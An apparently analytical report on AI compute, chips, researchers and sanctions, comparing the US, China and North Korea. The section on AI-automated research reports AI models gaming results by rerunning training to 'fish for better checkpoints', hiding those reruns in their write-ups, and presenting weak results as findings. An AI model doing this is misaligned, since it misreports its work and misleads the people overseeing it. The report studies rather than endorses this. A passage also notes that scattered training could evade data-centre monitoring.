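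Huawei has trouble obtaining memory as well as manufacturing chips. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor so that data reaches it fast enough, and export controls cover this too. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2026. Chinese factories should narrow the gap to 11 times by 2028, but by then Nvidia will get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI adds that the software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented, so Chinese developers prefer to train on Western hardware when they can get it.

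Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s have been smuggled into China. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which Epoch AI notes is generally legal. American policy has changed more than once. Tighter controls halted Nvidia's official sales to China, and Huawei then became the country's largest source of AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. At the time of that report, Nvidia was preparing to sell China the more advanced H200. According to an article published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, which supports keeping the controls, three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself before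 2028 or 2029. If that is even roughly right, US licensing decisions affect China's supply of computing power more than Huawei's engineering does.

Germany, Japan and France also play a marginal part, mainly because of capital, since export controls don't limit what they can buy. The largest data centres cost tens of billions of dollars, and American technology companies have both the money and the customers to justify spending it. *US vs China*, a dashboard that draws on Stanford's AI Index, puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The real ratio is lower than 23 to 1 because these figures leave out Chinese state spending, which is large.

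China has an advantage in electricity. The chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis points out that China has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire American grid has. Huawei can therefore use more chips and more power for the same work. Each unit of computing at Horinger takes about two and a half times as much electricity as at Colossus 2. But plentiful power does not make up for a shortage of chips. Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad in September 2026 because it could not fill its orders at home, according to Shilov (2026), *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

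### Where North Korea falls

Nobody outside North Korea knows how many GPUs it has, so any estimate of its computing power has to start from an assumption. If it had 1,000 old consumer cards like those its researchers name, each sustaining 15 teraFLOP per second, together they would perform 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. Both figures are generous, since the researchers' papers describe at most four cards at a time and 15 teraFLOP per second is more than the Titan XP's advertised top speed. Even so, the total would only match about 45 of the chips DeepSeek used, which would fit in six modern servers. Colossus 2 has about 25,000 times as much computing power as this hypothetical collection.

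The table shows the FLOP for four training runs divided by this speed. The calculation for Colossus 2 assumes that the entire site trains one model at DeepSeek's efficiency, though nobody would use the site that way.

| Training run | FLOP | 1,000 old GPUs | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small chatbot of 2023 (7 billion weights, 1 trillion tokens) | 4.2 × 10²² | 1 month | 2 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 7 years | 2.5 hours |
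| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10²⁶ | 210 years | 3 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,060 years | 16 days |

The first row is the most relevant to North Korea. With 1,000 cards and enough text, the country could train a small chatbot of its own in weeks. With the four cards described in the papers, the same job would take 22 years, which is consistent with the South Korean INSS brief's estimate of "decades".

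Training DeepSeek-V3 on a thousand RTX 2070s would take at least seven years. A standard training setup stores about 16 bytes for each weight, to hold the weight itself, the latest correction and some running averages. For 671 billion weights, that comes to nearly 11 terabytes, but the cards have only 8 terabytes of memory in total. Engineers can reduce the memory needed, as DeepSeek did, but the cards would also have to exchange results constantly. Ordinary network cables are hundreds of times slower than the links between data-centre chips, so most of the cards would be idle most of the time. Epoch AI has calculated that training runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of resources even for rich companies, because somebody who starts later with better chips and methods will overtake them. North Korea can't count on getting better chips, but after seven years its model would be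 far worse than one its engineers could download.

Money is less of an obstacle than it appears from these numbers. A cluster that could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days needs about 35,000 H100-equivalents. At Colossus 2's cost per H100-equivalent, the cluster would cost $1.1 billion, well under half of the $2.8 billion in North Korean thefts that the MSMT counted. The FBI says North Korean hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, which is about what the whole Horinger site cost. These comparisons overstate what North Korea could buy, because laundering reduces the stolen money, smugglers charge a premium, and the weapons programmes have first claim on what is left. Even without these constraints, North Korea could not afford Colossus 2 itself, at $35.8 billion.

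Electricity gives a similar result. South Korean government estimates put North Korea's generation at roughly 25 terawatt-hours a year, an average of a little under 3 gigawatts. The cluster of 35,000 chips would take about 30 megawatts, or 1 per cent of that, which a determined government could free up by cutting power to a few towns. Colossus 2 would take a third of the country's electricity, not counting cooling.

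North Korea could plausibly pay for and power a mid-sized cluster, but it would struggle to get the hardware. It would need more than 4,000 banned servers with eight chips each, plus networking equipment and spares. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers brought almost 20 times as many chips into China, but they were supplying a country full of data centres and commercial buyers, where a shipment of servers attracts little notice. A Chinese middleman with 35,000 advanced chips would have eager customers at home and no need to risk American sanctions by selling to Pyongyang. China's own chip shortage may do about as much as the UN ban to prevent large sales to North Korea.

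### Cheaper training

All these times assume DeepSeek's 2024 methods, and methods improve quickly. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026), the American start-up Magic reported matching the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much newer system than V3, with about one-fiftieth of the computing power. The run used half as many FLOP as OpenAI's GPT-3 did in 2020 and cost about $500,000. A second run, ten times larger, cost about $4 million and produced a model that beat every base model then available to download.

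A base model has been through pretraining only, and Magic's comparison concerns how well each one predicts text it has not seen. Turning such a model into a useful assistant takes further work. Even so, the result changes the figures for North Korea considerably. Half the computing power used to train GPT-3 is about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which the imaginary collection of 1,000 old cards could perform in four months. The problems of memory and networking would remain, but a ministry might approve a four-month project. North Korea would also lack the recipe, which took Magic's researchers years of experiments to find.

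Kaplan concludes more generally, as 机器之心 reports, that better algorithms have driven so much of the recent progress that a company could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which safety laws in California and New York start to apply. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this "really bad news" for proposed treaties that would limit AI by monitoring large clusters. Another commenter added that secret projects would be easier than the designers of one such plan had assumed. Nesov replied that it depends on how much computing power the dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and new methods cut that to a third, a copy would still need 10²⁶. A large company or a middling power could afford that much computing, but 1,000 old graphics cards would still take two centuries to do it.

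Kaplan also maintains that computing power is perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, reinforcement learning and the production of artificial training data all use a lot of it. He works for Anthropic, which may bias him, but the company's spending of $10 billion a quarter on computing power suggests that it has found no way to do without it. Cheaper training mostly helps followers, because a developer that learns a method the leader found through a thousand experiments needs only one run to use it. The falling costs that Toner described therefore help a state with very little computing power only if someone publishes the method or the state's own researchers can work it out.

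People who argue that computing power matters less than Americans think usually cite efficient Chinese models. *US vs China* reports that by March 2026 the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 2.7 percentage points on a ranking in which people compare answers, down from at least 17.5 points in early 2023. China narrowed the gap with roughly a seventh of America's chips. Some American models are efficient too. Stanford HAI notes that OLMo 3.1 Think, which has 32 billion weights, nearly 90 times fewer than Grok 4, does about as well on several benchmarks because its training text was carefully selected.

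This is strong evidence that a country can build excellent models with far fewer chips than the country that has the most, but we can infer little from it about a country with almost none. China's 2 million H100-equivalents are more than 40,000 times the collection imagined here for North Korea, a far larger ratio than America's to China's. Chinese companies also behave as though they still need hardware, despite their gains in efficiency. DeepSeek is the most famous for doing more with less, yet Gerke reports in *Huawei Ascend 950DT* that it is planning a cluster of around a gigawatt with Huawei chips. That cluster would be comparable to Colossus 2 in electrical power, but not in computing power.

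### Training on scattered machines

A state could also try to get around the shortage by combining many small groups of chips in different places. In ordinary training, each chip works on its own batch of text, and after each step, which typically takes a few seconds, all the chips pool their corrections to the weights. Developers therefore put them in one building with very fast connections. For a model with 10 billion weights, each round of corrections takes up about 20 gigabytes. Sending this over a 100-megabit-per-second internet line would take about 27 minutes, so the chips would sit idle nearly all the time.

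In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that reduces how often sites must exchange data. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps before the sites merge the results. A transfer of 27 minutes is tolerable if it happens once every few hours. In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train a 10-billion-weight model on machines spread over three continents. By the formula, that run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, a fiftieth of what DeepSeek-V3 took and less than a thousandth of what a frontier run takes.

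China has instead made the connections between sites faster. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a network that links computing centres in 40 cities by dedicated optical fibre and supposedly achieves 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl sells data-centre services and is repeating the operators' claim, so there is some reason to doubt the figure. If it is close to right, China could make up for having no Colossus 2 by pooling sites like Horinger, though this would not give it any more chips.

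Scattered training would make a secret project harder to find. Inspectors look for large buildings with heavy cooling and their own substations, the features Cottier and Bye used to measure Horinger. A few dozen cards in each of twenty university basements would not stand out in satellite images, which is a real problem for verifying limits on AI by watching data centres. North Korea would gain less, because spreading the work over more sites doesn't reduce it and may add slightly to it. Renting or hijacking machines abroad would help more than linking those at home. But finishing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would take about 770,000 cards, each running at 15 teraFLOP per second, wherever they were.

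## How much do researchers matter, and can AI replace them?

Two teams with the same chips can produce very different models. Magic's fifty-fold saving in computing power, for example, came from people who found a better way to train. The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100s, gives an idea of how such improvements happen. In October 2024 one entrant introduced Muon, a new rule for turning a model's errors into corrections to its weights. It cut the training time by 21 per cent, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, according to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, an essay on LessWrong.

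Inventing Muon took one server and some clever mathematics, but using it in a large model took more computing power and further research. The Chinese company Moonshot AI adopted it for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights released in July 2025. In a large trial run, Moonshot's engineers found that some of the numbers inside the network grew so large that they could have ruined the training, and they had to invent a correction to limit them. A laboratory limited to small runs might never have encountered the problem.

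Large training runs also break down often. When Meta trained its biggest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, mostly from faulty hardware. Someone has to write the software that finds the broken part, works around it and restarts from a recent saved copy. The H800s that DeepSeek was allowed to buy exchange data more slowly than H100s, so its engineers wrote low-level code that lets the chips calculate and communicate at the same time. Their skill made up for part of the performance lost to export controls.

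Published papers leave out much of this knowledge. DeepSeek released V3's weights and a long technical report, but not the training text. Researchers also rarely write up failed experiments, although a list of them would save a follower months. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied research inside Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is indirect evidence, since companies have other reasons for secrecy, but Anthropic evidently thinks its competitors could use unpublished knowledge. Employees who change jobs carry some of that knowledge with them, which helps explain why Meta reportedly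 offered a few researchers more than $100 million each in 2025.

### Where the researchers are

The best-known count of leading AI researchers by country is several years old. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, tracked researchers whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of these researchers working in the United States fell from 59 to 42 per cent, while the share working in China rose from 11 to 28 per cent. The share who had earned their first degree in China was higher, rising from 29 to 47 per cent over the same period.

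The evidence that Chinese researchers are leaving America is mixed. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 were still working in the United States. China's rise therefore seems to owe more to researchers who start their careers there than to those who return.

DeepSeek is the best test of whether such people can build a leading model without foreign training, because its papers name their authors. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up the education, jobs and citations of everyone named on the company's first five major papers. The Hoover Institution, the Stanford think tank that published the study, released an update in June 2026 that added two more papers.

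| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors whose careers could be traced | 201 | 271 |
| Share of these always at Chinese institutions | 55.2% | 53.5% |
| Median citations, all authors | 249 | 681 |
| Median citations, key team of 31 | about 700 | 1,200 |

The key team is the 31 people who appear on every paper. A Hoover Institution article on the first study makes foreign training look even less important. Only 49 of the 201 researchers had ever held a research post in the United States, and most of those stayed for a year or less. By the time of the study, 171 were at Chinese institutions and 15 were with American employers.

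These figures show that a state can rely on home-trained people for much of the work, but the evidence is less clear for the key team. Only ten of its 31 members have spent their whole recorded careers in China, a lower share than among the authors in general, so experience abroad may matter more for this team than for the rest of the project. The 80 authors with any American affiliation are also the most cited group, with an average of 4,108 citations each, though a few heavily cited people can raise an average a lot. Citation counts are also hard to interpret here because DeepSeek's papers became famous in 2025, which raised the counts of everyone listed on them.

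Zegart and Johnston conclude that China now trains excellent AI researchers who never pass through America, and that America fails to keep the researchers it trains, since 70.3 per cent of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. The first conclusion follows from the data, but the second doesn't really, because a sample drawn from a Chinese company's papers will consist mostly of people who work in China. Carnegie started with researchers in America and found that nearly all had stayed.

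*Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025), by the same authors, challenges the assumption that the United States has a natural lead in talent. According to the Hoover Institution, it also infers that export controls on chips may slow China's progress but will not stop it, because China's researchers are so good. A list of the authors of DeepSeek's papers can't show whether that is true, because DeepSeek's staff never had to work without hardware. Its parent company, a hedge fund, had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the controls began. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

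DeepSeek's home-trained staff stayed in China, but they could still draw on foreign research and the experience of other Chinese companies. A student in Beijing can read foreign papers, use the same free software as everyone else and spend a summer at Microsoft's research laboratory in the city. Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot and DeepSeek then compete to hire the best graduates, who take what they have learned from one company to the next. A smaller and more closed country has to produce its specialists without most of these advantages.

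### Can people stand in for chips?

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If researchers' pay rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, a laboratory will use somewhat more computing for each researcher. The elasticity is the percentage by which computing per researcher rises. If it is well above 1, the laboratory can make up for a shortage of one input with plenty of the other. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits what the laboratory can produce.

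Take a laboratory with 100 researchers and 10,000 chips, and a poorer rival that has only 100 chips. In the standard formula, with the two inputs weighted equally, research output is

output = (½Kʳ + ½Lʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the rival's computing power and L is its staff, both as fractions of the rich laboratory's, and σ is the elasticity. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. When σ is 2, r is ½, and a rival with 1 per cent of the chips and the same number of people would produce (½ × 0.1 + ½ × 1)², or about 30 per cent, of the rich laboratory's output.

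| Elasticity | Rival's output with 100 researchers | Researchers the rival needs to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 361 |
| 1 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 2% | No number is enough |

A government could find 361 researchers. But at an elasticity of 0.5, it could hire everyone in the country who can program and still reach no more than 2 per cent of the rich laboratory's output, because they would all have to share the same 100 chips.

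*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to measure the elasticity for AI research. It uses data on staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Wages rose while the price of a given amount of computing fell steeply, and the companies used far more computing per employee. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of 2.58, which means that people and computing replace each other easily.

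They then tried a second version, in which research depends on how many near-frontier experiments a company can run. It assumes that researchers can only tell whether an idea will work in the best current models by testing it on a model of nearly that size, so the tests grow as the models do. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

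Neither estimate deserves much trust. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on how much computing went into research, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming the number of frontier experiments never changed, and that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The high estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89 in one of their checks, which calculates chip prices differently. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but this one moves the estimate from above 1 to below it. In the example above, the change would raise the number of researchers the rival needs from about 300 to nearly 7 million.

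People who follow the leading laboratories often assume something in between. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, giving an elasticity of exactly 1. With a hundredth of the computing power, a laboratory would advance at about 13 per cent of the speed, and it would need 43 times as many people to make up the difference. The exponents are informed guesses, and insiders disagree about them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026) gives a guess that AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. A statement from Anthropic implied a figure closer to forty times.

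If the high estimate is right, a state with able people and few chips could stay within reach of richer countries by training more mathematicians and having them think harder about each experiment. If the low estimate is right, most of those mathematicians would be idle, at least if the state wanted a frontier model. The low estimate is less discouraging for modest aims, because it is based on counting experiments relative to the size of the model that the laboratory is building. A team that wants a small chatbot can test its ideas on even smaller ones, as the entrants in the nanoGPT contest do.

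DeepSeek's history fits a middle value best. Its engineers got a great deal out of inferior chips, but they had thousands of them, and the company still wants many more. No one has data on a serious laboratory with only a handful of chips, so any elasticity estimated from OpenAI and DeepMind is weak evidence about North Korea. The formulas also cover only the research, not the training run that follows it. A thousand old graphics cards would need seven years to train DeepSeek-V3, and extra staff would not shorten that unless they found a method that needed less computation.

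### Can AI models supply the missing labour?

A state short of skilled people as well as chips might hope to have AI models do the research. The leading companies already use their own models this way. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimates how much of its research its model Claude performs. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, gives the main figures. In August, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from about 1 per cent five or six months earlier. It worked with people on more than 90 per cent, and did none of the measured work entirely by itself. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

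The estimate uses a scale from Epoch AI, which divided the work of a frontier company into over sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Anthropic had its own models do the rating. Even if they rated fairly, 26 per cent of the work may not amount to 26 per cent of the progress, because the tasks that people still lead may delay the rest. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude writes code so fast that the people who review it have become the bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a theoretical paper, models research tasks as complements, so work done only by people limits total progress however fast the rest goes.

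METR's study measured results instead of tasks. Over 11 weeks, a small team reviewed internal performance data and staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. The size of the speed-up is very uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies.

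METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Tadepalli's objection concerns the computing power used for experiments, which a company has good reason to expand once AI gives it more ideas to test. After accounting for this, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. If he is right, a state that obtained Claude's help but no more chips would benefit much less from it than Anthropic does.

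Anthropic also has hundreds of excellent researchers to direct the agents. Two experiments in 2026 tested how well AI models do without such researchers, which is closer to the situation of a state that lacks them.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that Epoch AI ran. Its researchers chose a recent paper on post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. The paper's method, SDPO, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper, to invent a method that beat a strong baseline. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and Sol seems to have got that much by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

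Both models then made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 barely mentioned the reruns in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. An experienced researcher would catch this, but a ministry using AI because it has no experienced researchers might not.

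Epoch AI also ran tests relevant to countries that rely on published research. It tested newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper, and in a separate trial gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of them matched the original score. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO but abandoned it after several bad results. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a partial version. All the models had access to the idea but lacked some of the skill needed to make it work.

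Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents more freedom. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of access to the model, and further credit for GPUs. The agents could use the internet but could not look up the unpublished answers. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would any conference submission.

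The agents did all the engineering without help, yet both papers failed badly, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible hypotheses, similar to those of the human authors, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. In both cases, they gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They stopped before their time ran out and spent less than half of the $3,000, even though they had repeatedly judged the papers inadequate in their own reviews. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures recurred.

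Agents do far better when a computer can score each attempt. The Next Web describes an Anthropic experiment in which nine Claude agents worked on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between training on those judgements and training on correct answers, for about $18,000. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in a week. The LessWrong essay on apple picking reports that an AI system's version of a piece of GPU code used in biology beat the best human version by more than 15 per cent. The human experts said the system had followed much the same strategy as the best people "but executed better".

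On this evidence, AI models can already supply much of the engineering labour that a country lacks, but less of the judgement about what to try and when to give up. This weakness in judgement may not last. Owen and Bye write that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have, and both experiments mainly tested models that their makers have since replaced.

Research done by AI also takes a lot of computing power. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 attempts by 18 models at a version of the nanoGPT contest. Each attempt used eight of Nvidia's H200 chips for up to eight days, or at most about 1,500 GPU-hours. The sample tasks of OpenRSI, a project that tests agents on more realistic model development, take about 5,800 to 20,900 H100-hours per run. These figures cover only the experiments, not the computing power needed to run the agents.

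At the speeds assumed for the training runs above, an old gaming card takes 22 hours to do what one of DeepSeek's chips does in an hour. Four of these gaming cards would need almost two years for the experiments that Epoch AI gave each model, and 13 years for the largest of OpenRSI's tasks, if the work fitted into their memory at all. A thousand of them would need three days for the experiments and 19 days for the task. AI that can do researchers' work would probably most help countries like the United Arab Emirates, which can buy thousands of advanced chips but has few people who know how to use them.

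## How does North Korea train and recruit AI specialists under sanctions?

North Korea's engineers have far fewer ways to learn from other people than DeepSeek's had. Their government restricts their internet access, and since 2016 the UN Security Council has tried to stop foreigners from teaching them.

### What the UN resolutions forbid

Paragraph 17 of UN Security Council Resolution 2270, from March 2016, requires every member state to prevent "specialized teaching or training" of North Koreans in subjects that could help the country build nuclear weapons or missiles to carry them. The listed subjects include nuclear and aerospace engineering, as well as "advanced computer simulation and related computer sciences". The ban covers teaching on a state's territory and teaching by its citizens abroad. Eight months later, *Resolution 2321* clarified that the ban includes advanced materials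 science and advanced electrical, mechanical, chemical and industrial engineering.

Lawyers could argue about whether this rule covers a course on language models. Simulating a warhead and training a neural network take similar mathematics and often the same chips, so a cautious university would refuse to admit a North Korean student to the course. But the rule depends on what the teaching could contribute to, so a government that wants to admit the student can argue that machine translation is unrelated to missiles.

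Another, broader rule in Resolution 2321 suspends scientific and technical cooperation with anyone who represents North Korea or has its official sponsorship. In practice this covers almost every North Korean scientist, since they work for the state. Medical exchanges are exempt. In nuclear science, aerospace and advanced manufacturing, a Security Council committee must approve each project. In all other fields, including most of computing, a project can go ahead if the foreign government decides it won't help the weapons programmes and notifies the committee beforehand.

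In 2017, the UN Security Council's Resolution 2375 banned work permits for North Koreans, and its *Resolution 2397* gave states 24 months to send home all North Koreans earning income on their territory. It exempted people who are also citizens of the host country and people, such as refugees, whom international law protects from return. The Council aimed to cut off money for weapons, but the rules also closed the legal route by which a North Korean programmer could have worked at a foreign company for a few years and brought its methods home.

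Enforcing the sanctions is up to host governments. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) found North Korean IT workers in at least eight countries, years after the deadline for sending them home. Between 1,000 and 1,500 were in China. North Korea also planned to send 40,000 labourers to Russia, including several groups of IT workers. Study is harder to monitor than work because a student leaves no payroll or export records. The UN panel that could have questioned a government about a suspicious course no longer exists.

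### Gifted schools and two universities

Domestic training begins with mathematics. Officials pick children each year through regional competitions and send them to schools for the gifted, according to NK Insider. The best go on to Kim Il Sung University or Kim Chaek University of Technology, the country's main engineering school.

Even a small country has many able children to recruit. North Korea has roughly 350,000 people of each age, so picking one in a thousand yields 350 a year, about as many people as are credited across DeepSeek's seven papers. Not all of them go to the AI institutes. NK Insider reports that some gifted pupils end up working on nuclear weapons, and the MSMT says Moranbong University has long supplied military hacking units with graduates, often from well-connected families. The security firm DTEX says food, housing and healthcare help keep such recruits committed.

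Programming contests offer some outside evidence of the quality of North Korea's training. In 2023, students from Kim Il Sung and Kim Chaek universities took the top four places in a contest run by the American company HackerEarth, and the winner scored a perfect 800. Contestants enter from their own computers, so they could have helped each other. The International Collegiate Programming Contest is a better test because its finalists compete in one hall under supervision. A Kim Chaek team came eighth in the 2019 finals in Portugal.

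The contestants solve short problems with known answers, and they need only one computer. Someone who does this well can probably write fast, correct code, which AI laboratories value. The contests don't test whether a person can choose a promising experiment, or work out why a training run has begun to fail after seeming to go well for a week.

In July 2025 the ruling party's newspaper announced that universities would open AI departments, which it called essential to producing talented people, according to Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Ventures into AI*. Students who entered in 2026 will graduate around the end of the decade. Until then the main centre is Kim Il Sung University's AI institute, which has since helped build the Fountain of Wisdom chatbot. Its earlier products include Ryongma, a translation program for seven languages that has run on North Korean phones since 2021. Lee's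 *North Korea to launch AI education through new university programs* reports that two weeks before the newspaper's announcement, the institute said it wanted to use GPT technology to replace human intellectual labour.

Lee also describes a special feature on AI in a 2025 issue of *World of Science*, a North Korean magazine for general readers. It focused on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two years earlier, a long time in this field. The magazine may lag behind the specialists, but a year later they were training a small version of GPT-2.

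### Research Center 227

The most quoted claim about North Korean AI recruitment comes from *N. Korea ramps up cyber offensive*, a March 2025 article in Daily NK, a Seoul news site that relies on anonymous informants inside North Korea. It reported that Kim Jong Un had ordered a new Research Center 227 for the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the intelligence agency that commands the country's best hackers. Work on the centre supposedly began on 9 March in Pyongyang's Mangyongdae District. The bureau was reportedly choosing about 90 outstanding graduates in programming, automation and information security, who would stay in Pyongyang and write tools for hackers abroad, including AI that steals information. The centre would operate day and night.

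All these details come from a single unnamed source. Other outlets repeated them, including SC Media, which added "allegedly". The MSMT describes several other hacking units using its members' own information, but it has only one sentence on Research Center 227, which it attributes to media reports and independent researchers. The footnote cites DTEX and a Daily NK article from 2010, fifteen years before the centre's reported founding. DTEX calls the unit "AI centric" and thinks it equips other North Korean hacking groups. DTEX may have its own evidence, but the public can't check it.

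The centre probably exists in some form, since the MSMT has seen North Korea's hacking force grow quickly and a unit that writes tools for it would be useful. It is less certain that the centre specialises in AI. If the figure of 90 is right, the recruits would make a respectable research group, but they would work on hacking. Nothing in the original report suggests that they would train language models.

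### Who writes papers with North Koreans

The analyst Hyuk Kim counted 161 North Korean AI publications between 2017 and 2023 in *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (38 North, August 2024). He collected about 800 technical terms from North Korea's official standards for AI vocabulary and from the index of an AI textbook, then searched Scopus, a large database of academic papers, for work by North Korean authors that used them. He also corrected entries that mislabeled South Korean institutions as North Korean. North Korea ranked 145th of 160 countries, close to Togo and Swaziland.

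Researchers at institutions in at least 12 countries co-wrote papers with North Koreans, most often in China, which accounted for roughly 70 of the papers. Several of the most active Chinese universities are in the north-east, near the North Korean border, and some Chinese partners are on an American trade blacklist because of their links to China's army. Kim found no sign that the joint work had direct military uses.

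Both the ranking and the figure of 70 are rough. The search terms included general statistical methods used in many fields, so some of the papers have little to do with AI. The count also leaves out domestic journals. Kim warns that the number of papers a country publishes is a poor measure of its technical ability. The pandemic also matters because North Korea sealed its borders from early 2020 until 2023, almost half the period he studied.

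Two papers that Kim examined closely illustrate such cooperation. In one, from 2017, North Korean, Chinese and American authors used a small neural network to control an electric motor for industrial robots. It had the same funding as a 2016 paper by the same four people, so the project may have begun, and perhaps finished, before the UN suspended scientific cooperation. The other paper appeared in June 2019, well after the suspension. In it, a researcher at an American university's campus in South Korea and two from the Pyongyang University of Science and Technology improved software for reading printed Chinese characters, using decades-old methods that need no GPU.

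Ryongho Jon, a North Korean co-author of the motor paper, had earned his doctorate at Northeastern University in China, where another co-author was a professor. Doctoral students spend years working in someone else's laboratory and can learn a great deal there that is never published. Counting joint papers misses most of this learning, so Kim's study may be a better guide to who knows whom than to how much North Koreans have learned.

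### Students and agreements in Russia

Russia has become the country most open about teaching North Koreans. Kim Kwang Hyok, director of Kim Il Sung University's AI institute, said in a 2025 interview covered by The Moscow Times, "We are sending exchange students, interns and researchers to countries including Russia." The account doesn't include how many went or what they studied.

North Korean and Russian universities formalised their ties in autumn 2026. Kim Jong Un visited Kim Il Sung University on 30 September for its 80th anniversary and told it to build exchanges with well-known foreign universities. At about the same time, the university signed cooperation agreements with the state universities of St Petersburg and Novosibirsk, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *От признания дипломов до взаимодействия вузов* (2026). Russia and North Korea also agreed to recognise each other's degrees.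 Russia's deputy minister for higher education expects this to help lecturers and young researchers move between the countries. More than 70 universities sent representatives to a joint meeting in Pyongyang.

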